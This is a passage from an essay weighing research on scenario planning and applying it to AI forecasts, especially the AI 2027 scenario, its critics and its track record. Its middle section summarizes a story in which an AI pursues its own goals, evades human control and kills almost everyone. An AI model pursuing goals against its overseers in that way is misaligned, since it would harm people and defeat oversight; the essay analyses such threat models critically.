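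The scenarios people build can also depend on what they hear first. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first encountered a real but one-sided view of the business environment. This view could dramatically alter the scenarios they then built. A facilitator's choice of opening speaker may therefore matter a good deal.

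Phadnis and colleagues studied whether scenarios led experts to choose more flexible strategies for a federal transport agency. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside. Experts picked the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the scenario workshop and 50% of the time after seeing several scenarios. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

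The researchers could not keep a control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Even without scenarios, people might have changed their minds after a day of talk with well-informed colleagues, or from filling in the same form again, especially one with seven levels of confidence. The flexibility result rests on 351 pairs of answers from only 27 people, and one person's 13 answers are likely to be similar. The researchers' test treated the answers as independent, which overstates how sure anyone can be that the shift was real. The shift probably was real, given its size, but the scenarios may not have caused all of it.

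In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. As the method's supporters would predict, people who worked with scenarios more often chose policies that held up across the full range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

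### Whether the decisions are better

More flexible or cautious decisions are not always better. If a region's bridges are failing, it may need a new bridge in every scenario, and an agency that keeps its options open will build it late. To show that decisions improved, a study needs a standard for judging them.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves. People who have put a lot of work into a decision tend to think well of it. The framing result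 is more convincing, because a choice that changes with the wording must be wrong at least some of the time.

 

A business game gives a firmer standard, since its designers know which strategy wins. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a multi-round game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and, as a result, more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, although successful companies may most need encouragement to change. Because the game rewarded change, anything that encouraged players to try something new would have appeared to work. A fair test would include games in which the best move is to keep the old strategy.

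Evidence from real companies is weaker. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the cause may run the other way. Strong firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning, for instance because they can afford a planning department.

In 2009, the European Environment Agency reviewed the literature evaluating the use of scenarios in public policy. It found little systematic evaluation. There were more signs that scenarios helped officials frame issues early on than that they shaped particular policies.

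Most of the remaining literature consists of case studies. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the many success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* does so, comparing a failed exercise with a successful one. It concludes that interviews beforehand can help to show whether an organization is ready for scenarios. Managers who prop up a failing strategy, put off hard choices or pass them to someone else are poor candidates for the method. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on two cases.

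### Accuracy

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the Good Judgment Project, a competing team that included Tetlock, ran on its own forecasters. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Some worked alone, some saw other people's forecasts but still worked alone, and some worked in teams. The training took about 45 minutes. Participants then estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until each question closed.

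The team scored them with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. These are the average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
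|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone**, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Saw others' forecasts**, first week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| **In teams**, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

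Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did best, by margins too large to be explained by chance. The benefit of scenario training was small and came mostly in a question's first week. It had almost disappeared by the middle of the question's life, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. For a sense of scale, someone who always gave 53% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.44 on yes-or-no questions, and always giving it 55% would score about 0.41.

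This training was very different from scenario planning at Shell. It taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees, but nobody wrote a set of contrasting stories or tested a plan against them. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while the transport agencies were planning 30 years ahead. Forecasters also had to state probabilities, which Shell's planners generally avoided.

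The training also included warnings against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100% to a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. Scenarios tend to cause both errors, and Tetlock's experts had made the second one in their forecasts about Canada. The experiment can't separate the effect of imagining more futures from that of the warnings. It does show that people can learn to think in scenarios without becoming less accurate, at least if they are warned about these errors.

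Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened (the base rate), to average several estimates and to beware of overconfidence. In the second year the team kept this training and dropped the scenario version. Someone with 45 minutes to improve their forecasting should probably use the time to learn about base rates.

### The dispute over experiments

Some researchers doubt that much can be learned about scenario planning from experiments. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued more generally in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organizations behave. A scenario exercise depends on who takes part, how well they get on and what the company is worried about.

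Derbyshire and colleagues reply with a comparison from medicine, where recovery may depend on both a drug and social support, but doctors can still test each alone and then the two together. They want experiments to show what effects scenario planning has, and case studies to show how it produces them. Their argument seems right. The objection also creates a problem for the method's defenders, because if every exercise is too particular to compare with any other, another company can't learn from Shell's experience what to expect.

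Salo (2023), in *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, points out that experiments can require many participants. A study comparing few scenarios with many, numbers with words, students with managers, and strangers with close colleagues would have 16 combinations to test. With five people in a group, it would need 80 participants to observe each combination once, and several times that for a reliable result. Nobody could take part twice, because the first exercise would affect the second. Salo also thinks the value of scenarios depends on how turbulent the world is, and that in a stable business they might only add paperwork. He still wants more experiments, but expects them to reveal general patterns rather than predict how a given workshop will turn out.

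Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failed replication. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that exact repetition is unrealistic, so researchers should test the same idea in different ways, and that a different result in a new setting isn't really a failure to replicate. Yet they count the transport workshops as evidence against Schoemaker's explanation. Schoemaker objected in *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation* (2023). By Derbyshire and colleagues' account, he complained that they had ignored Kuhn and Sniezek and misdescribed the workshops, and pointed out that his 1993 paper had never directly tested the conjunction fallacy as a cause. They accept the last point, but reply that a single experiment settles nothing and that the weight of evidence matters. Schoemaker has the stronger argument about the workshops, since the transport experts never gave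 the kind of range that he had measured.

Derbyshire and colleagues would most like to see an experiment on the staff of a real company during a real scenario exercise, repeated at several other companies. They believe such a study is feasible and that a research council would pay for it, although it would be hard to keep participants from talking to staff who didn't take part.

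## What the evidence means for scenarios about AI

The best-known scenario about AI breaks Shell's rule against prediction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story in which AI overtakes humans within three years, and states that its "goal is predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the small group that produced it. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging.

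The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. Its AI systems learn to do most programming, then most AI research, and by the end of 2027 they outperform the best humans at every intellectual task. China steals one of the systems, which leaves OpenBrain only months ahead. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their latest AI is pursuing its own goals, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control.

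### How likely the team thought the story was

Several research supplements with numerical forecasts accompany the story, but the story only partly follows from them. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, that the team forecast computing power early and copied the figures into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Much later, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting, they finished the forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast progress would go afterwards. Those forecasts mainly explained the reasoning behind the existing plot.

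Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began, meaning that he thought superhuman AI was as likely to arrive by then as later. By publication his median was 2028, and other members of the team had later ones. They kept 2027 for the scenario because it was still about the most likely single year, although the most likely year can easily have less than a 50% chance of being right. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, one of the supplements, gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for AI that could take over the coding in AI research, and two of the three ranges extended beyond 2050.

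In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. The chance of events following this particular plot must be far lower. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the AI has in the story.

Choosing the most likely event for each month wouldn't have produced a realistic story either. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. The best guess for any one month is that none happens, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few extraordinary events.

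The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same breakthroughs on the same dates and separate only when the committee votes, so they are not a set of contrasting scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), is closer to the traditional method. It combines six uncertainties to produce five futures, and leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* never has to consider a world in which progress stalls, and may be swayed much as the transport experts were by the one scenario their group had discussed.

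### Two separate objections

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem to apply the conjunction fallacy to AI. He writes that people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are poor at judging their probability. He thinks AI 2027 persuades through storytelling and complains that the team neither described other scenarios nor estimated how likely they were. His argument is sound as a warning to readers.

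Marcus's arithmetic is less convincing. He supposes that the darker ending depends on eight developments, gives each a 5% chance, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The result is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. But the developments are closely related, since an AI that can do most AI research makes several of the others much more likely. If the first has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%. That is still unlikely, but it is hundreds of millions of times Marcus's figure.

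A physicist who blogs as titotal raised a different objection, to the model the team used to forecast when AI would automate coding. In one version of that model, the length of the coding tasks AI can complete doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity by then, however short the tasks are at the start. Titotal argued that the team had given little evidence for choosing this curve.

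Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's points were right and led to changes in the model, but he rejected the suggestion that such forecasting has little value. The team replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one.

Fixing the model would not address Marcus's criticism, because even with a perfect forecast of coding automation, the rest of the plot would still be one path among many. If the team had published the model without the story, titotal's criticism would apply just as well.

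### Long chains and alternative routes

Tversky and Kahneman warned that a story made of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. In one possible scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, progress speeds up sharply, the resulting systems have goals that nobody intended, and companies deploy them widely anyway. If someone gives each of these five steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, that implies about a 33% chance for the whole scenario.

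| Steps completed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

This person's own figures imply that the whole sequence probably won't happen. This holds even if the steps aren't independent, because each 80% is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

The opposite mistake is to treat 33% as the chance of the outcome itself. Companies might deploy AI with unintended goals even if progress never speeds up sharply. If there is a 20% chance of the same outcome when this sequence fails, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.20, or about 46%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who list the steps to an event can make it seem too unlikely by overlooking other routes, hesitating to give any step a very high probability, or forgetting that success at one step makes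 the next more likely. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages surely has a better chance of surviving the fourth.

Marcus writes that the entire scenario fails if any single step does. That is true of the plot of AI 2027, but humans could lose control of AI without China stealing anything or a committee holding a vote. These other routes make disaster more likely, but defenders of the scenario can't use them to argue that its particular plot is more likely.

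### Using a story to test a policy

The AI Futures Project's main defence is that writing a concrete story exposes gaps in an argument. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. Someone who proposes to "win the race" with China, for example, has to say what the winner does next, and someone who proposes retraining displaced workers has to name jobs that AI won't soon take as well.

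The team reports that, while writing a later scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but realised that much of the technology needed to verify such a deal didn't exist. They added a crash programme to build it, and this changed their policy priorities. This is a small but clear example of a scenario changing what its writers recommend, although nobody can yet say whether the new recommendation is better.

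Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he and his coauthors tried to write a version of AI 2027's slowdown ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the politics realistic. This might show that a long pause is difficult to achieve, or only that they couldn't imagine how it would happen. People who know more about diplomacy might have written a realistic version.

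Whether a policy passes the test also depends on which scenario the writer chooses. The essay argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of AI 2027, where OpenBrain can't stop without losing its lead to China, but concedes that liability might work well if the main danger is people misusing AI. The team distinguishes its method, which aims to strengthen one plan, from scenario planning, which explores many possibilities. But the essay also recommends policies that work in many plausible worlds, and planners need contrasting scenarios to check for that.

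The essay acknowledges that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they have glossed over, that a best guess may not be very likely, and that people rate easily imagined events as more probable. It also notes that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of.

The team also hoped that a specific story would prompt people to write rival scenarios, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. Some people sent in alternatives, but Lifland found them less exciting than the team had hoped. The prizes haven't yet produced a set of equally developed scenarios for readers to compare.

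### The record so far

AI 2027 contains many dated claims, so people can check it in a way they can't check most scenarios. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
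| Top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power, so the team preferred to average by category.

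By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70–90% of the story's. They counted the section about China as a miss, since there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

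In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This surprised them, since in August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

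The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 but had begun to move earlier again by April 2026. All of its members now think AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would choose AI researchers over the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

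Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is accelerating but doubts that the acceleration will carry over to other fields. Progress there may depend on collecting data that AI researchers can't generate for themselves, which METR's report doesn't address. The disagreement is about one conditional probability in the chain, and a step-by-step scenario makes such disagreements easy to locate.

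### One story can't settle the value of the method

The team's assessment of its own story changed a great deal between February and November 2026, but the case for or against scenario planning did not. If AI does overtake humans in 2027, the forecasters might deserve the credit that people will naturally give the scenario. Kokotajlo had a good record before this project, and the story drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Nobody knows how well the same team would have done with a table of dates and no story.

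The correct details shouldn't be counted as separate successes. Company revenue, coding ability and AI's contribution to research tend to rise together when progress is fast, so one good judgment about speed can account for a dozen correct predictions. A miss would be just as hard to interpret, because if the team thought there was a one-in-five chance of progress this fast, they already considered slower progress more likely.

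### Effects on readers

AI 2027 reached a large audience. Marcus notes that US vice-president JD Vance claimed to have read it, and Lifland thinks many readers rightly came to see that superhuman AI could arrive soon. But neither the team nor its critics report measuring readers' beliefs or policy choices before and after reading it, and no published experiment seems to have done so for any AI scenario. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes a public engagement exercise, but it was meant to explore how people perceived the scenarios. Claims that AI scenarios inform readers, like claims that they mislead them, rest on experiments about other subjects.

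### Joining scenarios to scored forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal would let planners check some of this. Planners break each scenario into a cluster of questions about events that should happen soon if the world is heading toward that scenario. Forecasters give probabilities and receive scores as the questions resolve. The results gradually show which scenario reality most resembles, so planners can revise their plans before the long-term outcome is known. For AI, one cluster might cover chip supplies and another how much research AI systems do on their own.

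Several groups have tried parts of this:

- The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, began a panel on AI in 2025 that it planned to run for three years. It gave experts and skilled forecasters descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each one closest to reality. This turns a loosely worded scenario into something that researchers can score, but not until 2030.
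- The forecasting platform Metaculus and FLI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held a workshop that turned about twenty indicators of AI risk into forecasting questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.
- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey designed to track something like the view of the future in AI 2027. Its questions have already resolved. Forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.
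- The AI Futures Project adjusts its own expectations by comparing events with its story and estimating how much faster or slower reality is moving.

These exercises can show whether forecasts were accurate, but not whether adding scenarios to forecasts improves accuracy or decisions, because none compares people who used both with people who used only one. The closest thing to such a test is still the Good Judgment Project's experiment with scenario training, whose questions were about geopolitics.

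Researchers could run a direct test by randomly assigning policy staff to read AI 2027, a contrasting set of scenarios such as GO-Science's, a list of forecasts with no story, or a set of scenarios with forecasts attached. Participants would estimate the chance of a few outcomes from any cause before and after reading, then recommend a policy. If the questions resolved within a year, the researchers could score the estimates, and they could check immediately whether the recommendations had changed.
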